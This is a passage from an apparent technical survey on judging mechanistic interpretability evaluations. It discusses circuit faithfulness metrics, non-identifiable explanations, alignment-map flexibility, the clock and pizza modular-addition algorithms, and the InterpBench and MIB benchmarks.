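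Their objection to the GPT-2 results is stronger. The suspicious direction changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, whereas DAS had reached about 85% in earlier work on Alpaca. Anyone who required a high IIA would have rejected the direction without an extra test. However, Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components in a circuit often contribute to the same function, so one component can matter without changing many answers alone. This is reasonable for real components, but researchers who accept partial effects therefore need the extra test more than those who require a high IIA.

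The two sides later came closer to agreement, and Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, became a co-author of the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticised. Comparing a direction with the whole component takes one more intervention, and in this case it would have been enough to indicate a possible problem.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Automatic methods produce many candidate circuits, and researchers usually keep the one with the highest faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this picks the better circuit. They were concerned about "context distortion", in which replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. A circuit might then score well because it works well with the replacements, rather than because it does what the model does.

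Their main experiment used four tasks with published circuits, including indirect object identification and completing Python documentation. They ran four search methods up to 30 times per task and trimmed every circuit to the size of the published one. They then compared each pair of circuits from the same task and method on two measures:

1. Faithfulness $F$, on 100 validation prompts. This is higher the closer the circuit's output probabilities $p_S$ are to the full model's, $p_M$:
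$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$
2. Held-out behaviour $Q$, on 100 other prompts. On three tasks, this is how often the circuit's answer matches the full model's, mistakes included. On the fourth, which asks for a year later than a given one, it is how often the answer is valid.

A pair counts as misranked if one circuit has the higher $F$ and the other the higher $Q$. The table gives the share of misranked pairs, with the average loss in $Q$ from following the faithfulness score in brackets. $Q$ always used resampling, while $F$ used each of the three replacements in turn:

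| Search method | $F$ with resampling | $F$ with averages | $F$ with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP (attribution patching on connections) | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG (the same with integrated gradients) | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC (removes connections one by one) | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP (learns which connections to keep) | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

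With resampling, between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs are in the wrong order. Over all four methods, the rate was similar for all three scores, at 18.0% with the score above, 16.4% with the logit difference and 17.6% with a difference in probabilities.

The losses matter as much as the rates, and with resampling they average 2 points or less. With one answer per prompt and three replacement prompts for each, 1 point is 3 answers out of 300. Two circuits this close could easily swap ranks between one set of prompts and another, even if the researchers used the same score on both. Measuring how often $Q$ on the validation prompts ranks a pair differently from $Q$ on the held-out prompts would show how much of the 13 to 24% is sampling error.

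Larger losses occurred in another experiment, in which Geng and colleagues made candidates by swapping parts of the published circuits for other components, without any search. With resampling, 2,879 pairs were misranked on the four tasks, and 333 of these lost at least 5 points. On the task with years, the misranking rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zeros, at an average loss of 25.5 points. But the result with zeros compares $F$ under zeros with $Q$ under resampling, and Miller and colleagues had already found that changing the replacement changes the score. The resampling column is therefore the fairest test of whether faithfulness misleads, because it uses the same replacement for both.

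To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs, half from the four tasks and half from artificial models with known mechanisms. Each pair had a loss of at least 0.5 points and was misranked on both sets of prompts, so these misrankings were more reliable than a typical one. They left both circuits unchanged but restored some of the signals outside them to their values in the full model. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections on the validation prompts, each restoring between 5% and 80% of the available groups of connections. A pair counted as repaired only if the same selection also corrected the order on the held-out prompts.

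This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs. The successes with 80% restored are weak evidence, because both circuits then receive most of the full model's signals and differ little. The 60 pairs repaired at the 5% level are stronger evidence. In the median case, the researchers restored the inputs to a single component. This supports the view that a few missing inputs can decide which circuit scores higher.

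However, with up to 50 attempts per pair, some selections might reverse almost any close ranking. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often restoration makes a correct ranking wrong. If that happened nearly as often, the 96 repairs would mainly be evidence that these rankings are fragile. Restored signals may also contain information that the circuit could not have computed, which is why Geng and colleagues offer restoration as a diagnosis and not as a new score.

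$Q$ has a similar weakness, because it also comes from running a circuit with everything outside it resampled. The "better" circuit is therefore better only in an altered context. By this measure, the published circuit for Python documentation matches the full model on only 34% of held-out prompts, and it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the circuit itself. $Q$ also counts only the top answer, whereas $F$ compares all the probabilities, so the two could disagree without any distortion. A circuit can also match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. The experiment therefore establishes that two reasonable tests of a circuit often disagree, and that the signals around the circuit affect the outcome.

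Restoring one activation at a time, as Arora and colleagues did for recall, largely avoids this problem because it doesn't require isolating a circuit from the rest of the model. Sun and Toneva's comparison of GPT-2 with Pythia is more vulnerable to it because it starts from circuits that other researchers had selected. Nobody has found a way to isolate a circuit without changing the inputs that its components depend on.

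## When several mechanisms fit the same evidence

Even if the swapped activations are natural, no backup component interferes, and the model answers exactly as the hypothesis predicts, a rival hypothesis may predict the same answers. The experiment then gives no reason to prefer either one. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if perfect data would leave only one possible value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that mechanistic explanations aren't identifiable in this sense under the usual criteria.

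Redundancy is one cause. If two routes through a model each produce the right answer alone, a circuit containing either route alone matches the model's output perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this case to show that even correct causal methods can recover several explanations of one behaviour. If either circuit were the full explanation, disabling its route in the full model would destroy the answer. The answer survives because the other route still produces it. Adding interventions on single components therefore rules out both circuits and makes the explanation unique again, but only for this kind of ambiguity.

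### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with six hidden neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could search every possible explanation instead of stopping at the first good one. They tried the two strategies researchers normally use.

The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. When every possible circuit was run as its own network, 85 computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in each of these circuits were then labelled with logic gates that fit their activations. On average, 535.8 sets of labels fit each circuit, for a total of 45,543 across all 85.

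Several mechanisms can fit the same evidence because a neuron's values can be labeled in different ways. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if we count only 0 as "false", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "true". The labels must also fit the neurons before and after it, but this often leaves several possibilities.

The second strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network. There are 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and NOT within the depth the researchers allowed. They tested two of these and found 159 ways to place the intermediate steps on the neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Each algorithm had some of these placements.

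The figure of 45,543 exaggerates the problem because circuits that differ by one connection count separately. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from some added noise, so the data rule out few circuits. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed every interchange intervention and belong to two different algorithms.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline stopped at about four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones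 had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Méloux and colleagues argue that if people only want to predict and control a model, several explanations may serve equally well, just as physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics. If people want the one true explanation, current criteria aren't strict enough to identify it, even when combined with a preference for the smallest circuit. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out, and testing it against several criteria.

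An evaluator who wants to know whether a model uses the intended mechanism can accept many explanations that differ only slightly in where they locate that mechanism. But if even one remaining explanation involves a shortcut, the question is still open.

### Alternatives in pretrained models

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the same ambiguity in pretrained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one asking for the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In most cases the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

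Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer:

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions with two separate subsets that did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Alternative subsets seemed to be more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a small margin between the two answers and for 4 of the 13 with a larger one. The study was small and exploratory, and Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and larger margins after seeing some of the results. Activations from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect is general disruption. Still, someone who found only one of these subsets would have good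 causal evidence for it and no sign that another existed.

Different neurons might carry out the same computation in different places. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study that found structurally distinct circuits implementing one computation. The paper's own experiments varied seven choices that researchers make when they search for a circuit, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Having several circuits is therefore sometimes harmless, but we can't tell when from their structure alone.

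### When the alignment map does the work

The choice of alignment map can create a much larger ambiguity. Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates an activation before swapping part of it, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. Any reversible function $\phi$ will do. With $h_b$ and $h_s$ as the activations for the base and source inputs, the intervention is

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}[\phi(h_b),\, \phi(h_s)]\big),$$

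where "swap" replaces the coordinates assigned to one variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
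3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost always holds for a Transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

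The result holds for roughly the following reason. By the second condition, different inputs produce different activations, so a sufficiently complicated $\phi$ can act as a lookup table. For every combination of base and source, it returns an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. Every intervention then succeeds, but only because $\phi$ contains the algorithm.

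The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could. Their first task was to judge whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. With rotations, IIA for the algorithm that first compares the objects within each pair fell substantially in the network's third layer. With a flexible non-linear map, IIA was near-perfect in all three layers, so the apparent evidence about where the network stores the two comparisons disappeared. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%. For an algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object, however, IIA stayed near 50%, probably because the map wasn't flexible enough.

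For language models, the task was again to complete a sentence about two people with the right name, and the algorithm had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. In Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, a non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% before the models had been trained. The untrained models couldn't do the task, so the theorem, which assumes that they can, doesn't cover this result. An evaluator who looked only at the IIA would have concluded that a random network had a method for solving the task.

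### Three ways to restrict the map

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter model, a rotation's IIA rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as a useful score should, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored near 100% throughout. But this restriction assumes that models store variables along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they don't always do so, in which case a rotation could miss a variable that the model uses. Even rotations sometimes reached an IIA above the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task.

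Another safeguard is to test the map on new inputs, though an ordinary test set isn't enough. The high scores above came from examples kept out of the map's training, but the map failed when the researchers also made sure that no name appeared in both the training and test sets. A variable for word order should work with any names, so the map had learned something about the particular names it was trained on.

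The third check uses the random networks. If a map scores 100% on both a trained model and an untrained copy, the score is no evidence about what the trained model learned. *CausalGym*'s control task, which tests whether DAS can make a model give arbitrary answers, has a similar purpose.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow, and researchers who used probes never settled the same question. In practice, though, the three checks together are demanding. If a map is simple, works with new names and scores clearly higher on the trained model than on an untrained network, a lookup table can't explain its score. The checks still don't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues swapped the activations of ordinary neurons, with no learned map, and found two algorithms that fit. Sun and Toneva accordingly treat alignment with an algorithm as necessary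 but not sufficient for a model to implement it.

### Clock and pizza

Two explanations can also compete because people describe the same process at different levels of detail. The best-known example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59 and concluded that they had learned two different algorithms. Both begin by placing each number on a circle,

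$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = 2\pi k/p,$$

where $p$ is the limit and $k$ sets the spacing of the numbers.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying coordinates, using the identity $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$ and its counterpart for sines. The score for each candidate answer $c$ is then

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c),$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

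The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a+E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\big).$$

The midpoint lies on a line at half the angle of the sum, so the algorithm still has to double that angle. This needs only absolute values, which an MLP can compute easily, whereas the clock needs multiplication, which attention can supply. The pizza's score is

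$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor makes the pizza less reliable for some pairs of numbers. On an ordinary 12-hour clock with $k=1$, the scores for the correct answer would be:

| Sum | Angles | Clock's score | Pizza's midpoint | Pizza's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 0° and 30° | 1 | at 15°, near the edge | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300° and 90° | 1 | at 15°, near the centre | 0.26 |
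| 2 + 8 = 10 | 60° and 240° | 1 | at the centre | 0 |

In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint contains no information about the sum. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. Zhong and colleagues found that a pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% when they left it with only one circle and 91.4% with three. A clock network with three circles got 100%.

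Intact clock and pizza networks both answered every question correctly, so the researchers needed other measures to tell them apart. One was how similarly the output responds to small changes in the two inputs, which was 99% in a typical pizza network and 33% in a typical clock network. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the clock, and wider networks tended to learn the pizza, with a sharp transition between them. Some networks may use a clock on one circle and a pizza on another. Only about a third of the one-layer Transformers arranged their numbers in clean circles, so the two algorithms are far from a complete list.

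### One scheme or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets people identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

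The number 59 is prime, so a network can't use exact remainders. Each circle instead favours a set of nearby candidates, where "nearby" depends on the circle's spacing. With $m$ circles of frequency $f_1$ to $f_m$ and a limit of $n$, the total score is about

$$h(c) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\cos\frac{2\pi f_\ell\,(c-a-b)}{n}.$$

At the correct answer, every term equals 1. A wrong answer may score well on one circle but is unlikely to score well on all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of $n$, and the clock, pizza and MLP networks they trained followed this pattern. Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza formulas already share this common core, since both contain $\cos w(a+b-c)$.

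A follow-up by much the same team makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, modelled each neuron in the first MLP layer as

$$N(a,b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi fa}{n}+\phi^L\big)+\cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi fb}{n}+\phi^R\big).$$

If the two shifts $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ are equal, the neurons of one frequency together contain only the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. The researchers trained 703 networks of each type and found that the shifts were nearly equal in most neurons, even in the standard Transformers that were thought to use the clock. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

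The follow-up's data support a shared scheme, but they also show differences between the two types of Transformer. The shifts had similar distributions in both types, but the difference was statistically significant. Zhong and colleagues' measure of how similarly a model responds to the two inputs still separated the types strongly, though not in every case. The follow-up also reports that a few first-layer neurons in the standard Transformers respond directly to $a+b$, which the pizza algorithm's midpoint alone can't explain. The standard Transformers may therefore lie on a range between the two algorithms.

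Whether the clock and the pizza are "the same" depends on the level of description:

| Level of description | Verdict on clock and pizza |
|---|---|
| Answers of the intact network | the same |
| Overall scheme, with several circles that each narrow down the answer | the same |
| First-layer neurons | very similar, but not identical |
| Formula for the output scores | different for numbers far apart on the circle |

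No level of abstraction is correct for every purpose, but some are too coarse for a particular prediction. With only one circle left, the pizza network failed completely at certain differences between $a$ and $b$, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The formulas predict this, but the shared scheme doesn't. The same issue applies to the revised verdict on Mamba, because Mamba "does induction" only under a broad enough definition. Sun and Toneva make the dependence on level explicit by defining an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction.

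### Models that mix mechanisms

A model may use one mechanism on some inputs and another on the rest, and an average can hide this. Suppose a hypothesis describes the model's mechanism exactly on 80% of inputs, and a swap works only if both the base and the source are among those inputs. About 64% of randomly chosen swaps will succeed, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The same IIA could come from a hypothesis that is not quite right for any input and fails on about a third of the swaps for each one.

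*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* tries to tell these cases apart. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately, and by layer 11 only the total remained. Between those layers, hypotheses such as "the model has already added the first two numbers" were only partly accurate.

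One hypothesis, that some part of the activation determines the total, scored 100% at every layer. But it explains almost nothing, because it includes no intermediate sum. Since the hypothesis that explains the least can have a perfect IIA, the researchers track each hypothesis's strength, or how much it explains, as well as its accuracy. They define strength as the share of inputs to which the hypothesis assigns an intermediate step.

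To combine hypotheses, they first record which swaps succeed between every pair of inputs. For each hypothesis, they collect the largest group of inputs they can find on which its IIA stays above a chosen threshold. They keep the hypothesis with the largest group, remove those inputs and repeat with the rest. They assign any leftover inputs to the empty hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues' earlier search on sentence pairs was stricter, because every swap within a group had to succeed.

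The researchers also trained GPT-2 small on a logic task with 64 possible inputs. At an IIA threshold of 80%, each hypothesis alone covered all 64. At 100%, the hypotheses in one comparison each covered half of the inputs or fewer, and together they covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%, although each of its parts covered less than half. Someone who accepted an IIA of 80% would have reported one mechanism for the whole task and missed that it holds exactly for only some of the inputs.

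These groups need a further test, because the researchers chose them using the same swaps that determine their scores. With enough hypotheses to choose from, some inputs will fit one of them by luck. A list of inputs also doesn't predict which mechanism the model will use on a new input, which would take a rule for when it switches. And the model may use the same algorithm in different groups. In the addition task, for example, it might always add the first two numbers but finish this step in an earlier layer on some inputs. Testing only one layer would then make a difference in timing look like a difference in mechanism.

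A model can also mix mechanisms on a single input. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, seemed to reach "Austin" both through Texas and by a shortcut from Dallas. Sorting inputs into groups can't separate two routes that are active on the same input.

### Ruling a mechanism out

A swap experiment gives stronger grounds for rejecting a specific mechanism at a specific site than for confirming one, because a successful swap also supports every other hypothesis that predicted it, including ones nobody has written down. A failed swap counts against every hypothesis that predicted success, however many others remain.

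In Mamba's case, for example, interventions between layers during associative recall ruled out the pair being stored at the value. That result still held when Arora and colleagues changed their account of how Mamba solves the task. They had replaced the whole activation, so there was no alignment map to choose and Sutter and colleagues' argument didn't apply. A failed search with DAS is weaker evidence because it can show only that no rotation found so far isolates the variable, which may still be there in a non-linear form.

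Rejecting one mechanism can still leave similar ones open. Mamba could still form the pair inside a layer, and the researchers later found signs that it does. If the answer depends on two sites together, failing to restore it from one of them rules out only the claim that this site is enough by itself.

Even so, an evaluator can answer the original question by rejecting several mechanisms. For the Transformer on recall, the rejections ruled out direct retrieval in either layer, leaving induction and any other mechanism that brings the key's identity to the value before the second layer.

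## Judging, reporting and using a mechanistic evaluation

A useful first step in deciding whether to trust a mechanistic evaluation is to check how well the same method does on models whose mechanisms are known. Readers usually can't check the result directly, because nobody knows the true mechanism of a large trained model.

### Models with a known mechanism

A compiler called Tracr can turn a short program into the weights of a Transformer that runs it. These compiled models are poor test cases because they are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they never use the same dimensions to represent several features. A method that does well on them could therefore fail on a trained model.

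Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore used Tracr's programs as blueprints and trained new Transformers to follow them. Their collection has 86 small models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for completing the sentence about Mary and John. Besides learning the right answers, each network $\mathcal{N}$ has to respond to interchange interventions as its program predicts. An older training method already required this for the components assigned to a step of the program. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for every other component $f$:

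$$\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathcal{N}_{f\leftarrow f(s)}(b)\big),$$

where $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base input. The penalty is zero only if swapping $f$ leaves the answer alone.

A small example shows why the extra penalty is needed. Suppose a network should compute $3x+2$, and the component assigned to this step does so. Two other components output $x$ and $-x$, which cancel. Every swap at the assigned component gives the predicted result, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. But with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the component that outputs $x$ changes the answer from 5 to 9. The supposed mechanism leaves out the two canceling components, and only interventions outside that mechanism reveal their effects.

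Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until every swap on the validation data, inside or outside the circuit, had the required effect. Training usually took one to eight hours per model on a single GPU. They then tested five circuit-finding methods on these models. ACDC, which removes connections one by one, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier work on hand-made circuits had not settled which of the two was better. Attribution patching did poorly in its plain form but was strongly competitive when combined with integrated gradients.

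InterpBench's models are more realistic than Tracr's, but each performs only one task and has too few features for them to overlap as they do in large models. The training procedure is also hard to extend. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied it to 30 more candidates and kept the 8 that passed a check on whether training had reproduced the program. A method that fails on InterpBench probably won't work on a large model, and even one that succeeds may not.

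### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built MIB to compare methods on pretrained models. One track is for methods that find circuits, and the other is for methods that find where a model stores a causal variable. The tasks include sentences about two people, two-digit arithmetic, questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and school science questions from ARC. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Researchers can develop a method on public data, but its leaderboard score comes from private test data. For the task with names, the private data includes names that don't appear in the public data.

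For the circuit track, each method has to supply nine circuits, containing from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. If $m$ is the logit difference between the right answers to the original and the altered input, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N})-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. MIB then combines the values for circuits $C_k$ of different sizes $k$ into two scores:

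$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher when circuits favour the right answer more strongly. CMD (circuit–model distance) is lower when circuits behave more like the full model, including any parts of the model that work against the right answer. CMD is therefore the metric to use for studying how the model solves the task.

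Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of an open competition on the benchmark. These are CMD scores on the private test data:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Colours, Qwen | Colours, Llama | Easy ARC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
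| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | – |
| Filtered selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | – |

The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of four methods. Filtered selection drops connections whose estimated effect changes sign when the training examples are resampled, and controls how many helpful connections go into the circuit. Both usually match or beat the older methods, but Arad and colleagues see no clear best method. Integrated gradients over inputs had the best average in the original study and is still a sensible default.

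Later papers report better results with newer methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, which computes gradients through a simplified stand-in for the model. RelP had the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two, but the paper compared it only with the methods from the original study. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own method with Matryoshka Attribution, also from 2026. On MIB's public test data, Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, while the paper's own method had the better CMD.

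Most of that lead in CPR came from overshoot, in which a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. The same problem appeared in the competition, where filtered selection had a higher CPR than integrated gradients over inputs on the colour questions with Llama (1.22 against 1.05) but a CMD about three times as bad. Someone who saw only CPR would choose the circuit that resembles the model less.

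CMD also has a weakness, which is that it gives small circuits very little weight. A circuit that recovered nothing at any of the nine sizes would score 0.75, about the same as random selection. The circuits with 20% and 50% of the connections contribute 0.60 of that 0.75, and all those with 1% or fewer contribute 0.014 in total. But researchers usually want circuits small enough for a person to understand, and CMD provides almost no evidence about those.

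MIB also includes one small model with a known circuit. There, the score is the chance that a method ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it:

| Method | Score on the known circuit |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, replacing with averages | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, replacing with another input | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 |
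| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 |
| Random selection | 0.44 |
| Exact interventions on connections | 0.28 |

The methods rank quite differently here than they do by CMD. The method that uses no intervention often has a CMD close to random on real models, but here it ties with the best all-round method. Exact interventions do worse than guessing, perhaps again because there are fewer examples. One model is too little evidence to overturn the other results, but it suggests that how well a method recovers a model's behaviour only partly predicts how well it recovers the circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding and testing circuits, reports several measures side by side for a similar reason.

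### Finding variables

In the track for causal variables, the score is IIA. These are averages over the layers of Llama-3.1 8B, in percent:

| Method | Position of the right option | The carried 1 | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 46 | 35 | 47 |
| Select neurons | 66 | 47 | 53 |
| Select features from a sparse autoencoder | 58 | 38 | 50 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 77 | 54 | 58 |
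| DAS with a simple non-linear step | – | 53 | 70 |
| DAS with a small non-linear network | 81 | – | 70 |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of features from a model's activations, with only a few features active at a time. These features were popular partly because researchers hoped they would match a model's real variables better than neurons do. On MIB, SAE features did no better than neurons, and DAS did better than both.

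The non-linear versions raise the score for cities by 12 points. Arad and colleagues advise caution because a flexible map can find variables that the model doesn't have, as the experiments on untrained models showed. Running the same maps on an untrained copy of Llama would help check this. If they also scored well there, the extra 12 points would reflect the map's flexibility rather than what Llama has learned.

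The scores for the carried 1 are ambiguous in another way. Llama gets 96% of the additions right, but DAS reaches an IIA of only 65% even in the best layer. Either DAS has failed to find the carry variable or Llama adds without one. MIB can't distinguish these possibilities, so it is better suited to choosing a method than to confirming a mechanism.

### What to ask for

The table below lists what a report on a mechanistic evaluation should contain and why. Most of the reasons come from cases in which a result looked convincing even though that item was missing.

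| Ask for | Reason |
|---|---|
| Rival mechanisms, named in advance, with the result that each predicts | A successful swap supports every hypothesis that predicted it. |
| The model's scores on the original and corrupted inputs | H3's perfect normalised score on recall came from a gap of 0.4 percentage points. |
| The same analysis on an untrained copy of the model | A flexible alignment map reached an IIA of 100% on networks that couldn't do the task. |
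| More than one kind of ablation | The same circuit can recover 87% of a model's preference under one procedure and well over 100% under another. |
| Several training runs, if the claim is about an architecture | One Mamba model retrieved the answer in a different layer from the others. |
| New inputs, including new names or values | One map worked on new sentences but failed on new names. |
| The same intervention on random components, equal in number | Almost any damage can lower a score that was low to begin with. |
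| Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Models that used the intended mechanism didn't generalise better on Treecall. |
| A result that would have refuted the claim | Without one, the researchers can explain any outcome afterwards. |

The last item matters most, and it takes no extra work. In *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, Tyler McCormick makes a related demand of researchers who use machine learning to explain natural or social systems. They should state the assumptions that single out their explanation, run a test that separates it from its rivals, or describe the explanations that remain and what would rule them out. McCormick writes about data from the outside world, where experiments are often impossible. Researchers studying a language model can change any of its activations, so they have less excuse for leaving rival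 explanations untested.

It also helps to see results for right and wrong answers separately. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) splits MIB's test questions this way. On the harder part of ARC, Qwen answered 315 questions correctly and 271 incorrectly. An average over all 586 could hide that a circuit explains the successes but none of the failures. The failures may be what the client most wants to understand.

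Barez and colleagues propose a more formal scheme with five dimensions:

- whether importance scores match the measured effects of interventions
- how much of the behaviour the explanation covers
- whether the findings survive new random seeds, settings and paraphrases
- whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific
- whether the explanation helps people to predict the model or repair it

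They want researchers to report all five, not just the most favourable, but warn that this may cost too much for a large study. For a client with a limited budget, the third and fourth are the ones to pay for.

Some of the formulas need care. Let $M$ be a measure of performance on behaviour $B$, such as accuracy. The necessity of a set of components is the share of performance that disappears when researchers ablate it:

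$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{ablated})}{M(\text{intact})}.$$

In Bick and colleagues' pruned Llama, disabling two attention heads reduced the MMLU score from 66.3% to 25.6%. Guessing gets 25%, so the model lost almost all of its above-chance performance. The formula gives 0.61 with the raw scores and 0.99 after subtracting chance from both.

Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested, including the target. If an ablation lowers the score by 30 points on the target and by 5 on each of two control tasks, specificity is 30/40, or 0.75. With ten such control tasks, it would be 30/80, or 0.38, although the ablation did the same thing. We can therefore compare two studies on this measure only if they used the same controls.

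### Falsifiable, reproducible, predictive

Lee and colleagues tie each of their three standards to a use. Repairing a known fault requires a falsifiable claim about its cause, with a stable component to intervene on, predictable effects and a clear criterion for failure. Detecting bad reasoning behind a right answer requires a reproducible explanation, and they count an explanation as reproducible only if it also holds on inputs unlike those used to develop it. Anticipating unseen failures requires an explanation that predicts behaviour under new conditions.

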